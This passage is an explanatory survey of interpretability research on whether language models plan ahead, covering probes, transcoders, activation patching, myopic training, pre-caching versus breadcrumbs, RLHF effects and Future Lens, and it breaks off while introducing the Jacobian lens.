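# Planning ahead inside language models, and whether features read at one position pick out discrete units

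## How a language model writes, and what counts as planning

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It writes in small pieces, each a word or part of a word, and computes each piece from the text before it. Yet the output often looks planned. A line of verse leads up to its rhyme, or the article "an" appears before a noun that turns out to start with a vowel. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, have therefore asked whether a model computes something about a later word before writing it, and whether that computation affects the words in between.

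Researchers look for signs of planning in the model's internal vectors, which are lists of numbers that the model computes for each piece of text. These vectors are hard to interpret because words and names often span several pieces, and each vector also carries information from the pieces before it. A researcher who finds the name of a city in one vector does not yet know whether the model stores the name there, or whether the vector contains information from a neighbouring piece or a prediction of later text. The researcher also does not know whether the model uses this information.

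### One sentence through a model

Take the prompt "The capital of Texas is". A program called a tokenizer first cuts it into tokens, the words or pieces of words that make up the model's fixed vocabulary. Suppose that each word here is one token, which gives five tokens at five positions. The model's task is to assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible sixth. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the probability of a whole text as a product of such steps:

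P(t₁, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

The model begins by looking up a vector for each token, its embedding. The five vectors then pass through a stack of layers (32 of them in Llama-2-7b, an open model from Meta), and each layer adds something to each vector in two steps. In the first step, components called attention heads copy information between positions. The head at position *i* gives a weight to position *i* and to each position before it, takes the weighted sum of their vectors after a linear transformation, and adds the result to the vector at *i*. In the second step a feed-forward network transforms the vector at each position separately, without access to the others, and adds its own result. For one position and one layer:

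new vector = old vector + output of the attention heads + output of the feed-forward network

The vector at one position after one layer is called a hidden state. Each layer only adds to this vector, so researchers call the running sum the residual stream.

At the position of "Texas", the first vector represents only the token "Texas". Attention heads can then bring in "capital" and "of", and the feed-forward networks can add facts about Texas. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) describes this enrichment of the subject's position. In the cases where attention later extracted the right attribute and ranked it first, that attribute had ranked only around 1,000th on average when tokens were scored from the subject's own hidden state. So "Austin" may well be present at "Texas", but as one of many attributes of Texas.

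The model predicts the next word from the last position, "is", so the information about Texas has to reach that position. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) traced this on similar prompts about countries in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, and identified two attention heads that carry the country's name to the final position. One of them also does part of the conversion from country to capital. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final hidden state by the unembedding matrix to get one score per vocabulary token, then turns the scores into probabilities. A sampling procedure then picks a token, say "Austin".

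In this procedure, attention uses only the current and earlier tokens. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced the transformer with a design that masks later positions, so that a prediction can depend only on tokens already known. As *An Introduction to Transformers* (2023) explains, adding a token to the text then leaves the vectors of the old tokens unchanged. The hidden states at "Texas" are the same whether the next word is "is", "was" or a full stop. If they contain "Austin", the model derived it from the first four tokens.

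The sampled token also becomes input for the next step. After the model writes "is", the next position starts from the embedding of "is", and attention heads there can still read the earlier states at "Texas". An early hidden state can therefore affect a word several steps later by two routes. Later positions may read it directly, or it may change the next word, which then changes what follows. Most disputes over planning are about which of these routes an experiment has found.

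This account fits decoder-only transformers with masked attention. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) calls this the standard architecture of the GPT, Gemini and Claude families, but notes that OpenAI has not disclosed the architectures of GPT-4 and GPT-5. The experiments on planning mostly use smaller open models, whose hidden states anyone can inspect and alter.

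### Reading a hidden state and changing it

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that tests whether a given property can be recovered from a model's hidden states. It is outside the model, and researchers train it on hidden states paired with the correct answers. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained a separate linear probe for each layer of two Llama models at each offset from three tokens back to one token ahead. Each probe used the hidden state at a single position to predict the token at that offset. High accuracy shows that the hidden state contains the information in a form the probe can use, but it doesn't show that the model's later layers use it.

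Probes require the researcher to name the property in advance. Researchers can use a sparse autoencoder to look for the properties a hidden state represents without naming them first. The autoencoder is a network that learns to rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature is a direction in the vector space and ideally stands for one recognisable thing. A transcoder is similar, but it takes the input **h** of a feed-forward network and predicts that network's output.

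**z** = f(W_enc **h** + b_enc), predicted output = W_dec **z** + b_dec

Here **z** lists how active each feature is, and training penalises activity, so nearly all entries are zero. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) apply transcoders with 163,840 features per layer to Alibaba's Qwen-3 models. To label a feature, a person looks at the texts on which it is most active and at the vocabulary tokens whose scores it raises. Hanna and Ameisen also connect the features into a graph, called a feature circuit, in which each arrow gives the direct effect of one feature on another or on the output. These effects can be calculated exactly only because the method holds the attention weights fixed, so the graph leaves out any influence a feature has on those weights.

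Unlike the methods above, activation patching changes what the model writes, and it can show which place in the network carries the information behind a difference in output. For example, one runs the model on "The capital of Texas is" and on "The capital of Ohio is", copies the hidden state at "Texas" into the Ohio run at the same layer and position, and checks whether the answer changes from Columbus to Austin. *Dissecting Recall* used a variant that works within a single prompt. It replaced the subject's later hidden states with early-layer versions, which undid the enrichment, and the rate at which attention extracted the right attribute fell by up to half.

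Researchers use steering to test whether a particular direction in the vector space pushes the output a particular way. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, use perhaps the simplest method. They average the hidden state at one chosen position over many prompts of one kind, and again over many prompts of another kind. They subtract the first average from the second, multiply the difference by 1.5, and add the result at that single position while the model generates. With dictionary features, researchers can be more selective and set one feature to zero (ablation) or multiply its activity. Too strong a push disrupts the model's output. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, do not count a case as planning when the steered output is nonsense, even if it formally passes their test.

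### From readable to used

These tools let researchers make three claims of quite different strength about a later word. The weakest is that the word is readable, meaning that a probe can predict it from a hidden state. A stronger claim is that the hidden state causes the word, so that altering the state in the right way stops the word from appearing. The strongest adds that the same state shapes the words in between in a way that prepares for the later one.

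The literature does not consistently use "planning" for any one of them. Two 2026 papers base their claims about planning on how well future tokens can be read from hidden states. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) probes hidden states for the next eight tokens of a written-out chain of reasoning. For the next two steps, the right token is among the probe's top five guesses more than half the time, and the paper concludes that the model plans the path to some extent. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) measures planning strength by the share of variance in future tokens that hidden states account for.

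Information can be readable from a network's internal state even when the network does not use it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that networks can encode linguistic properties incidentally, even when their task does not require them. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) gives a starker example. It looked only at trials where the model had answered wrongly, and found that a linear probe on the final layer still recovered the right answer with an accuracy of 0.739, about 37 times the rate of guessing.

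English speakers choose between "a" and "an" by sound, hence "an hour" but "a university". In *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, Kim and Lee (2026) found evidence that language models both encode this sound information and use it. To test for encoding, they trained a linear classifier on the embeddings of roughly 9,000 tokens whose spelling and sound agree, then tested it on the exceptions. It classified 41 of 41 correctly in a Llama model, 39 of 41 in a Qwen model and 49 of 50 in a Gemma model, so it was not relying only on first letters. To test for use, they built 500 artificial token vectors, varied each one only along the classifier's direction, and placed it in a Chinese sentence for the model to translate. This shifted the model's preference from "a" towards "an". The artificial tokens had not appeared in training, so the model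 could not have memorised an article for them.

Probes can also mislead because a model's hidden states are a function of its input, so a good enough probe may compute the target itself from traces of the prompt. Sion (2026), in the single-author preprint *Before the Choice*, ran into this problem when trying to decode the route a model had not chosen in a small symbolic world. In one design, identifying the chosen route was enough to determine the unchosen one by elimination. Sion then built pairs of worlds that ruled out this shortcut, and decoding scored 0.521, where guessing gives 0.5. Sion rightly does not conclude that the model had no representation of the other route, since a failed probe shows only that this probe could not detect one in that place. It is therefore a mistake to treat a null result as proof that a model does not look ahead, or to treat every successful probe as evidence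 of a plan.

### Forward and backward planning

Maar and colleagues and Hanna and Ameisen both divide planning into a forward and a backward part, with slightly different boundaries.

Maar and colleagues define forward planning as creating, at an earlier position, a representation that encodes properties of a later goal token. Backward planning is using that representation to generate the tokens before the goal. The planning is implicit if the representation is in the hidden states, and explicit if the model writes the plan out. For planning to be successful, the early representation must also help cause the model to produce the goal token, and the tokens in between must make the goal more likely.

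Hanna and Ameisen make causation part of their account of latent planning. On this account, a model with an input of *n* tokens engages in latent planning only if it has a representation of some token or concept *t* with two effects. In forward planning, the representation causes the model to output *t* at position *n* + *k*, where *k* is greater than 1, which excludes ordinary next-token prediction. In backward planning, the same representation causes the model to write a context that "licenses" *t*, meaning one in which *t* fits.

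Maar and colleagues would therefore count a hidden state that encodes a coming word but has no effect as unsuccessful forward planning, while Hanna and Ameisen would not count it as planning. This difference matters less in practice because both groups test by intervention. The backward condition is harder to test. Hanna and Ameisen concede that it is difficult to measure whether a context licenses one particular word, since most contexts allow many. Maar and colleagues' version, which requires the intermediate words to raise the goal's probability, is easier to quantify.

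Nainani and colleagues offer a third definition, which applies to single features of a sparse autoencoder. A feature counts as planning for a later token (the goal) if it promotes that token and if suppressing it early changes the next token, changes at least one token between that one and the goal, and removes the goal from the output. Taken literally, this is stricter than the other definitions because it rules out cases like "an accountant", which Hanna and Ameisen count even though no token separates the article from the noun. It is also looser, because it requires only that the words in between change, not that the original words lead up to the goal any better than their replacements. An intervention that simply produced a different fluent sentence without the goal would therefore pass.

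Of these, Hanna and Ameisen's pair of conditions seems the most useful standard, because it specifies what each part of a plan has to do. They test it on two small cases of their own.

The first is a model that always prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe on the hidden state at "4" could predict the "10" three steps later without error, and could do the same at any other distance. Later numbers are readable here without any planning, because the model can add two to the last number at each step and doesn't need to represent 10 in advance. The probe has only learned that 10 comes three steps after 4.

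The example also shows why interventions need care. Suppose a researcher steers the state at "4" along the probe's direction from "10" to "20". Since the probe reads the later number off the current one, this may in effect change the model's representation of the current number to 14. The model would then print 16, 18, 20, as if it had planned toward a new goal, even though it only ever adds two. A causal test of planning has to alter the representation of the later item without altering that of the present one. Sion makes the same reservation about interventions in general, that the evidence from them is only as good as their selectivity.

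The second case is the sentence about Texas. Suppose that the hidden state at "Texas" contains a representation of "Austin" and that removing it stops the model from writing "Austin" two tokens later. That satisfies the forward condition. But a model can predict the word in between, "is", without any information about Austin, because "is" would follow "The capital of Texas" whatever the capital was. Backward planning requires the "Austin" representation to help produce "is", and Hanna and Ameisen think this unlikely. They argue this from the sentence and do not measure it, though a simple test would be to ablate "Austin" at "Texas" and see whether the probability of "is" changes.

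Much of what a probe finds may be like the Texas case. A model that has just processed "Texas" is likely to activate facts about Texas, and some of them will appear in the text soon after. Detecting backward planning requires sentences where the words leading up to a later word depend on it, such as "an" before "accountant", or the words before "rabbit" in the second line of a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it".

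### A name spread over three positions

So far each word has been a single token, which made it easy to say where its representation was. But many names are split into several tokens. Feucht and colleagues give the example of "Calgary", which the model receives as "Cal", "g" and "ary". In every layer, the model computes a separate vector at each of these three positions, so we have to ask which vector, if any, represents the name.

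Masking settles part of this, because at "Cal" the model has no access to the letters that follow, and the text might go on to California or Calvin. Feucht and colleagues give the example of the Space Needle, a tower in Seattle. A model cannot add facts about Seattle at "Space", before "Needle" has appeared, since the text might continue with "Station" instead. The last token is the natural candidate because it is the first position where the model has access to the whole name. They add that this is not a firm rule, since a model may already have enough information to identify the Eiffel Tower after "The", "E" and "iff".

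The evidence on the last token is also mixed. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) reports that twelve models assemble words of two to six tokens at the last token, while the middle positions pass information along. *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (2025) finds that the last token's hidden state does not generally store the entire mention. Both findings can hold if a model combines the pieces into a meaning at the last position without keeping a copy of the pieces there. Saying that a position "holds the name" could therefore mean that it stores the combined meaning or that it stores the pieces themselves.

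The question about names overlaps with the question about planning, because a probe can return the same name whether the model is forecasting it or has already written it. If the text reads "The largest city in Alberta is Calgary", a probe might return "Calgary" at "is", at "Cal" and at "ary". At "is", it has detected a forecast of a name the model has not begun to write. At "Cal", it has detected a forecast of how the name will end. At "ary", it may have detected the finished name, or only enough of the pieces to guess the rest.

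## Why training on the next token can prepare for later ones

Standard pretraining scores a language model, at each position in existing text, only on the probability it gave to the next token. Some developers add a second score for tokens further ahead. *Future Lens* (Pal et al., 2023) showed that even with standard training, a single hidden state can reveal tokens several steps ahead. This is possible because an error at one position also changes how the model computes the hidden states at earlier positions.

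### How a later error reaches an earlier hidden state

The loss at position *i* is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token. The total loss on a text of *n* tokens is the sum over positions (some papers divide it by the number of positions, which changes nothing here):

L = ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ₋₁, where ℓᵢ = −log P(tᵢ₊₁ | t₁, …, tᵢ)

Training computes the gradient of this sum, which gives the direction in which a small change would raise the loss fastest, and moves the weights the opposite way. Let **h**ᵢ be the hidden state at position *i* after some layer below the last. Its share of the gradient is:

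∂L/∂**h**ᵢ = ∂ℓᵢ/∂**h**ᵢ + (∂ℓᵢ₊₁/∂**h**ᵢ + … + ∂ℓₙ₋₁/∂**h**ᵢ)

The first term comes from the prediction at position *i*. The terms in brackets come from later predictions and exist only because attention heads at later positions read **h**ᵢ. Losses at earlier positions do not appear because masking prevents those positions from reading **h**ᵢ. Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026), in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, call the first term the prediction term and the bracketed terms together the state term. No attention head reads the hidden state after the last layer, so only the prediction term remains there.

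In the training sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin", the correct next token is "is" at "Texas" and "Austin" at "is". If the model gives "Austin" a low probability, the gradient of the resulting loss flows back through the hidden state at "is" and the attention heads that copied information from "Texas", then reaches the hidden state at "Texas" and the weights that computed it. Training therefore pushes those weights toward making "Austin" available at "Texas", even though this doesn't help predict "is".

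The gradient from a later token's loss reaches the computation at earlier positions only through attention. The text is fixed during pretraining, so training doesn't reward the model for picking a word that would make the rest easier to write. A model can still learn to lead up to a later word by imitation, because human writers do this and the model learns to predict what they wrote.

### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

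The loss terms from later positions may not matter much. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) give two explanations for why hidden states help with later tokens. In the first, pre-caching, the model computes features at one position that are irrelevant to the prediction there but useful later. This can take capacity away from the current prediction, since the model has a limited number of layers and a limited vector size at each position. In the second, breadcrumbs, the features that best serve the current prediction are also the ones that later positions need, so the model provides useful information for later tokens without any training pressure to do so.

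To separate pre-caching from breadcrumbs, Wu and colleagues train models "myopically". A myopic model runs like an ordinary one, and its later positions still read the earlier hidden states. But training treats those earlier states as fixed numbers when computing the gradient, so no gradient from later losses flows back through them. Training therefore adjusts the weights only to help predict the next token, and any benefit to later positions is a by-product. The difference in loss between the myopic and the ordinary model is called the myopia gap. If the gap is close to zero, breadcrumbs are enough to do the task well, and if it is large, good performance needs pre-caching.

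Wu and colleagues also prove that this procedure converges to a model that is optimal for the present prediction given its own past. The proof assumes a convex loss with a single lowest point, which neural networks don't have, so support for using the method on real models comes from experiments.

### A task that requires preparation

The first experiment uses an artificial task in which preparation should pay off. At each of 64 positions the model receives a random number *x* and a flag. With probability 1 − *p* the flag is off, and the correct output is just the current *x*. With probability *p* the flag is on, and the correct output depends on the ten previous numbers:

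yₙ = sin(10xₙ₋₁) + sin(10xₙ₋₂) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀)

Computing sin(10xₙ) at position *n* never helps with the output at *n*, but it lets a two-layer transformer produce a later output by adding up ten values it has already computed. Otherwise, the model must compute all ten sines at once in its second layer, which is much harder with the same number of weights.

| Training | Loss at *p* = 0.01 | Loss at *p* = 0.1 | Loss at *p* = 0.3 | Loss at *p* = 1 |
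|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.096 | 0.016 | 0.0030 | 0.0074 |
| Myopic | 1.10 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.26 |

Wu and colleagues divide these losses by *p* to make the columns comparable. Myopic training did little better than a model that always outputs zero, which scores 1.26. The result for *p* = 0.01 is the most striking, because the ordinary model learned to prepare a given sine even though it had about a 90% chance of never being needed.

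Linear probes showed where this preparation happens. In the ordinary model, they could read sin(10xₙ) at position *n* after the first layer, but the sines of the previous ten numbers only after the second. Unlike in Sion's case, the probes could not have worked out their target from traces of the input, because the correlation between *x* and sin(10*x*) is below 10⁻²⁰.

### Ordinary text and larger models

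The gap between ordinary and myopic training was far smaller on natural language. Wu and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 from scratch on 4.6 million sequences of 64 tokens. The loss was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. With natural logarithms, the gap of 0.12 means that the ordinary model gave the correct token about 13% more probability, as a geometric mean. A third model, which could not read anything from earlier positions, had a loss of 5.33. So the myopic model got about 94% of the benefit of context without any training signal to prepare for later tokens.

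A small gap shows that a model could do nearly as well without pre-caching, but an ordinary model might still pre-cache a great deal. Wu and colleagues checked this by training another model whose earlier hidden states came from the frozen ordinary model, so that it could use all its computation to predict the next token. Its loss was 3.26, only 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's. Ordinary GPT-2 was evidently giving up very little accuracy on the next token to help with later ones.

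Gradient sizes are consistent with this. Throughout the training of Pythia-410M, a model from an open research suite, the gradient from the present loss was consistently larger than that from later losses.

When the same architecture learned to multiply, by contrast, the ordinary model correctly solved 99% of problems with a four-digit and an eight-digit number, and the myopic model solved 26%. Padding the numbers with extra zeros helped the ordinary model, apparently because it used those idle positions for computation. Padding hurt the myopic model, whose accuracy on pairs of five-digit numbers fell from 39% to 5% when the padded length doubled. How much a transformer pre-caches therefore depends on the data as well as the architecture.

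Pre-caching also seems to depend on model size. Wu and colleagues compared ordinary and myopic training on eight Pythia models, from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and the gap between the two widened steadily from 70 million upward. They concluded that breadcrumbs explain most of what small language models do, and that pre-caching becomes "non-negligible" in larger ones. This evidence is weaker than the GPT-2 result because the Pythia models had already gone through ordinary pretraining, and the experiment only continued it on 10 million short sequences. Part of the gap may reflect how badly myopic training disrupts a model that already relies on prepared information, rather than how well a large model could do if trained myopically from the start.

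### A third source, and the cost of doing two jobs

*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) revises the two-way split by dividing the gradient into direct, pre-cached and shared parts. A feature can appear at a position without helping the prediction there or being used at later positions. This can happen because a transformer uses the same weights at every position. If a feature is useful at position 40, training builds the weights that compute it, and those weights may also compute it at position 10. Rofin and colleagues call this circuit sharing.

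They measured the three parts of the gradient in a small transformer trained on random games of Othello. They trained it once, fitted probes for the state of each board square, then repeated the training identically and recorded how far each part moved the features towards their final form. For squares that have no bearing on which moves are legal next, the direct part had no clear effect (95% interval −4.69 to 2.74), the pre-cached part had a modest one (0.55 to 3.05), and the shared part had the largest (2.93 to 9.91). This result comes from a single training run, but it weakens the inference that information useless for the next token must be there because a later position needs it.

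Rofin and colleagues also repeated the myopic comparison on simple children's stories, with a four-layer model and ten random seeds. The loss was 3.29 with myopic training and 2.53 with ordinary training, a much larger gap than Wu and colleagues found. Probes for parts of speech and grammatical relations worked about equally well in both models, so simple syntax did not depend on pre-caching. The two studies' loss gaps are not directly comparable, however. In Wu and colleagues' version, later losses still train the weights that extract information from earlier hidden states. Rofin and colleagues describe blocking the gradient after that extraction, which would leave those weights largely untrained to extract useful information. Some of their larger gap may come from attention heads that never learned what to copy.

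Their result on a full-sized model points the other way, towards breadcrumbs. In Google's Gemma 2 2B they removed sparse-autoencoder features one at a time and computed a ratio for each:

Q = total change in the predictions after the next one / change in the next prediction

A high Q suggests a pre-cached feature. Rofin and colleagues then trained linear maps to predict tokens up to five steps ahead using one hidden state, and checked which features the maps relied on. Features with a high Q contributed less than those with a low Q. They call this strong evidence that look-ahead comes from overlap between what different positions need, not from implicit planning.

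The first half of that conclusion is well supported, at least for this model, but the second half doesn't follow. Suppose a representation of "accountant" helps the model write "an" now and "accountant" next. That feature counts as a breadcrumb because it serves the present prediction, but it also meets Hanna and Ameisen's backward condition. A representation of "Austin" at "Texas" is a good candidate for pre-caching, but it fails the backward condition because it doesn't shape the words in between. Evidence for breadcrumbs is therefore evidence against preparation that takes computation away from predicting the next token, but it doesn't settle whether the model plans in Hanna and Ameisen's sense.

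Monea and colleagues redesigned the transformer to test whether a model does worse when the same features must both predict the next token and inform later positions. Their version adds an extra step after every token. The model makes its prediction at the extra step, while later positions get their long-term information only from the original one. Separating the two purposes should bring no benefit if the same features serve both equally well, but it lowered the loss at all five sizes tested, by 0.042 at 53 million parameters and by 0.068 at 1.68 billion.

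The extra step explains most of that growth. A control model with the same extra step but no separation also improved, by 0.021 at the smallest size and 0.048 at the largest. Subtracting the control's improvement leaves about 0.02 for the separation at every size. So predicting and preparing do conflict, but the conflict looks small and, on this measure, doesn't grow with scale. These are mostly single runs, although a check with three seeds at one size confirmed the advantage over the control.

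### Models tuned with human feedback

Developers also train chat models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which favours whole answers that people prefer. During this stage the model writes the text itself, and an early word can raise or lower the score of the finished answer. This removes the restriction noted above for pretraining and is a reason to expect more planning.

In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model's hidden states can be used to predict later tokens. They trained linear probes on the hidden states at layer 28 of 32 in the base and RLHF versions of Llama 2 7B to predict the tokens one, two and three steps after the next one. Each probe used 100,000 tokens from one of two datasets. The probes predicted the RLHF model's own later tokens more accurately than they predicted the base model's.

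This could mean that the tuned model represents more about later tokens. It could also mean that those tokens are easier to guess, as they are for the model that only counts in twos. Li and colleagues themselves give this second explanation for the probe result. When the tuned models continued their own text, their top choice for the next token had an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for the base models. Probes on the base model's hidden states also predicted the tuned model's later tokens better than probes on the tuned model's hidden states predicted the base model's, which fits the same explanation.

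Li and colleagues argue that tuned models follow "implicit blueprints". They sampled 100 answers to each of 80 prompts, and on average the most common ten-token phrase appeared in 60% of a tuned model's answers. Long phrases recurred in the same order, with more varied text between them. When they adjusted the sampling so that a tuned and a base model produced about equally varied phrases, the base model was still less confident about its own text. This suggests something more specific than a general loss of variety. But the evidence comes from outputs, and a model could repeat the same phrases one token at a time without representing them in advance.

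Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measure how much tuning narrows a model's likely continuations. Their branching factor is the exponential of the average entropy per token, or the number of equally likely next tokens that would give the same uncertainty. Tuning reduced it by a factor of two to five overall, and in some cases from about 12 to 1.2 at the start of an answer. If those values held for three tokens, there would be more than 1,700 likely continuations before tuning and fewer than two after it. A probe's accuracy would then rise steeply even if the hidden states contained no more information about a plan. Base models also narrowed when given a short opening in the style of a tuned model, so tuning may mostly steer the model toward predictable continuations it could already produce. A fairer comparison would probe the two models on tokens about which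 they are equally uncertain.

Interventions avoid some of this difficulty. Nainani and colleagues applied their test to the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B. The base model solved only 7 of the 13 tasks on which the tuned model planned, but it also planned in many cases. On one task, finding a formula for the tetrahedral numbers, both versions had a feature promoting the correct "2", but the base model also had a competing feature for a minus sign, which led to a wrong formula. On another, suppressing the tuned model's plan to write "sort" reproduced the base model's failed answer. Thirteen tasks on one small model are limited evidence, but they suggest that tuning mainly changed which plan determined the output, and that next-token training had often already produced the ability to plan.

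## Reading upcoming words from a single position

Comparing base and tuned models showed that a probe can become more accurate just because the text becomes easier to guess. Anyone who reads upcoming words from a single position therefore has to ask how much of the answer came from the hidden state and how much from the reading method. Since 2023, researchers have tried methods ranging from linear maps to language models that describe a hidden state in prose.

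### Linear maps and transplanted states

In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) studied GPT-J-6B, an open model with 28 layers. Given the prompt "Madison Square Garden is located in", the model continues with "New York City". The hidden state at "in" has to contain information about "New", because the model is about to write it. Pal and colleagues asked whether it also contains information about "York", two positions ahead.

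Their simplest method was a linear map from the hidden state to a score for each of the 50,400 tokens in the vocabulary. They trained a separate map for each layer and each distance, up to four positions ahead. In another version, the linear map *f* predicted what the model's hidden state would be after the last layer at a later position:

f(**h**ᵢ) ≈ final hidden state at position *i* + 1

The model uses the final hidden state at "New" to predict "York", so its unembedding matrix can turn an estimate of that state into token scores.

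Pal and colleagues trained these maps on 100,000 tokens from the Pile, a large public text collection also used to train GPT-J, and tested them on another 1,000. They counted a prediction as correct if it matched what GPT-J would write, even if the original text differed. They used only places where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly. This favours predictable passages, so accuracy on unselected text would probably be lower.

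A linear map can find information only if a single matrix can extract it. To use more of the model's own computation, Pal and colleagues copied the hidden state at "in" to the same layer at the last position of an unrelated prompt, such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about". They then let the remaining layers run. If the model continues with "New York City", that information must have come from the transplanted state.

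A fixed prompt like this one may fail to bring out information that is present. In their last method, Pal and colleagues therefore replaced the words of the prompt with ten trained vectors. They left the model unchanged and adjusted the vectors to bring its predictions after the transplant as close as possible to its original ones. The same ten vectors serve every text at a given layer, so they can't store the answer for any one text, though they could learn to favour common continuations.

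The learned prompt was most accurate at layer 14, in the middle of the network. These are the results there for the token two positions ahead, split by the length of the token at the position that was read:

| Method | Tokens under 4 characters | Tokens of 4 characters or more |
|---|---|---|
| Linear map to the vocabulary | 26.5% | 23.9% |
| Linear map to the final hidden state | 24.9% | 24.4% |
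| Fixed prompt | 21.8% | 18.0% |
| Learned prompt | 46.9% | 52.1% |

For comparison, a bigram model, which guesses each token from the one before it, scored 20.1%. The linear maps did only slightly better at layer 14, and the fixed prompt did about as well. The learned prompt more than doubled the bigram model's score, giving the paper's headline figure of "more than 48%".

On names that span several tokens, the best method's accuracy fell slowly with distance, from 44% at two positions ahead to 42% at three and 37% at four. Pal and colleagues describe these scores as similar to or slightly below those for all text, so the method's success was not limited to these names.

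Accuracy peaked at the last layer for the next token and in the middle layers for later tokens. This fits the account of training above, in which errors on later tokens do not reach the hidden state after the last layer.

When Pal and colleagues measured the prediction of "York", their formula also gave the model "New" as the token after the transplanted state. The linear maps did not receive this token, so it may explain part of the learned prompt's advantage over them. A control that paired "New" with a hidden state from an unrelated text would show how much the transplanted state adds.

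The transplant also shows only that the state can make the model output "York" in another text. In the original text, the model can attend to "Madison Square Garden" again at the next position, so it may not need the state at "in" to carry any information about "York". These results come from one early model and English text and are now mainly of historical interest, but later methods face the same two problems.

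### What word statistics can explain

A probe can predict "York" without finding any representation of "York". It is enough that the hidden state contains a prediction of "New" and that "York" often follows "New" in ordinary text. Let B(w | v) be the share of cases in which token *w* follows token *v*. A score for each token *w* two positions ahead is then:

score(w) = sum over all tokens v of P(v | text so far) × B(w | v)

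Suppose the model gives "New" a probability of 0.9, and "York" follows "New" 40% of the time. The score for "York" is then at least 0.36, which is probably higher than for any other token. The 0.9 is the model's ordinary next-token prediction, and the 40% is a fixed fact about English that a probe can learn from its training examples. The model that only counts in twos is an extreme case, because its next number determines all the later ones.

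Another result from *Future Lens* is consistent with this explanation. The learned prompt was right about the following token 26% of the time when GPT-J gave its next token a probability below 30%, and 95% of the time when that probability was above 90%. Very confident predictions often occur inside fixed phrases, where the following token is easy to guess as well. For the prompt "Marty McFly from", the hidden state at "from" produced "Back to the Future" at layer 25. The model may have represented the whole title there, or only "Back" and the topic of films, with the rest following from familiarity with the phrase.

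Researchers use baselines to measure how well such shortcuts predict upcoming words. The weakest is the token-frequency (unigram) baseline, which always guesses the most common tokens. A probe that beats it must be responding to the text in some way. A bigram baseline also uses pairs such as "New York", but predicting a title like "Back to the Future" requires longer sequences. Pal and colleagues report a bigram result for only one distance. They suggest recurrent networks, an older type of language model, as a stronger baseline, but did not test them.

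A probe for upcoming words might simply memorise that "York" follows "New". Another check, called a control task, tests for this kind of memorising. The researcher assigns an arbitrary label to each token in the vocabulary and trains the same kind of probe to predict those labels. Since the labels follow no pattern, the probe can succeed only by recognising each token and memorising its label. If it does nearly as well on this task as on the real one, its success on the real one is weak evidence of what the model represents. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) cites Hewitt and Liang (2019) for the warning that flexible probes can memorise labels in this way.

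None of these baselines accounts for everything that can be inferred from context. If a hidden state represents "a recipe for bread", a probe can use it to predict that "flour" and "oven" are likely to appear later, even if the model has chosen neither word. Baselines can rule out the simplest explanations for a probe's success, but showing that the model has chosen a particular word requires either an intervention or a comparison with other words that would have fitted equally well.

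### Ordinary text as a control

Ma and Rui tested how far ahead such probes can predict in ordinary text. They took 1,200 sequences from the Pile, 1,000 for training and 200 for validation, and had models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families continue them, choosing the most probable token at each step. For every layer and several distances, they trained a linear probe to predict the token the model would write at that distance. They counted a prediction as correct if the right token was among the probe's top five guesses.

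The probes' accuracy fell steadily with distance in all three models. At eight tokens ahead, they did no better at any layer than the frequency baseline, which predicts common tokens. Ma and Rui ran this test as a control for their work on rhyming couplets, where probes predicted a rhyme word about eight tokens away far more accurately. The control suggests that hidden states don't routinely contain a readable forecast of a specific token that far ahead, which makes the rhyme result more interesting.

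However, the frequency baseline is a weak control. It doesn't rule out that the probes' higher accuracy at short distances comes from common word pairs rather than a representation of the later word.

The null result at eight tokens also has limits. The validation set contained about 21,000 token positions, which implies roughly 105,000 for training. Pal and colleagues used a similar number for their linear maps, but here the positions come from only 1,000 texts, and neighbouring positions share most of their context. The probe has to learn separate weights for every token in the vocabulary, and most words are rare in a sample of this size. A hidden state could also represent the topic or grammatical form of the coming words without specifying the exact tokens. The safest reading is that a linear probe trained on this much data cannot identify the specific token eight steps ahead in ordinary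 text.

### The Jacobian lens

Probes learn which tokens tend to come after a given hidden state. Another approach is to calculate how the hidden state affects the model's output, which requires no record of what came next. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic introduced one such method, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

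A Jacobian is a table of derivatives. Here it gives the change in each number of the final hidden state for a small change in each number of an earlier one. Let **h** be the hidden state at layer *m* and position *t*. A change to **h** can affect the final hidden state at *t* and, through attention, at every later position *t′*. This is the same path by which an error on a later token reaches an earlier hidden state during training. The lens averages these effects:

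J = average over texts, *t* and *t′* ≥ *t* of ∂**h**(final layer, *t′*) / ∂**h**(layer *m*, *t*)

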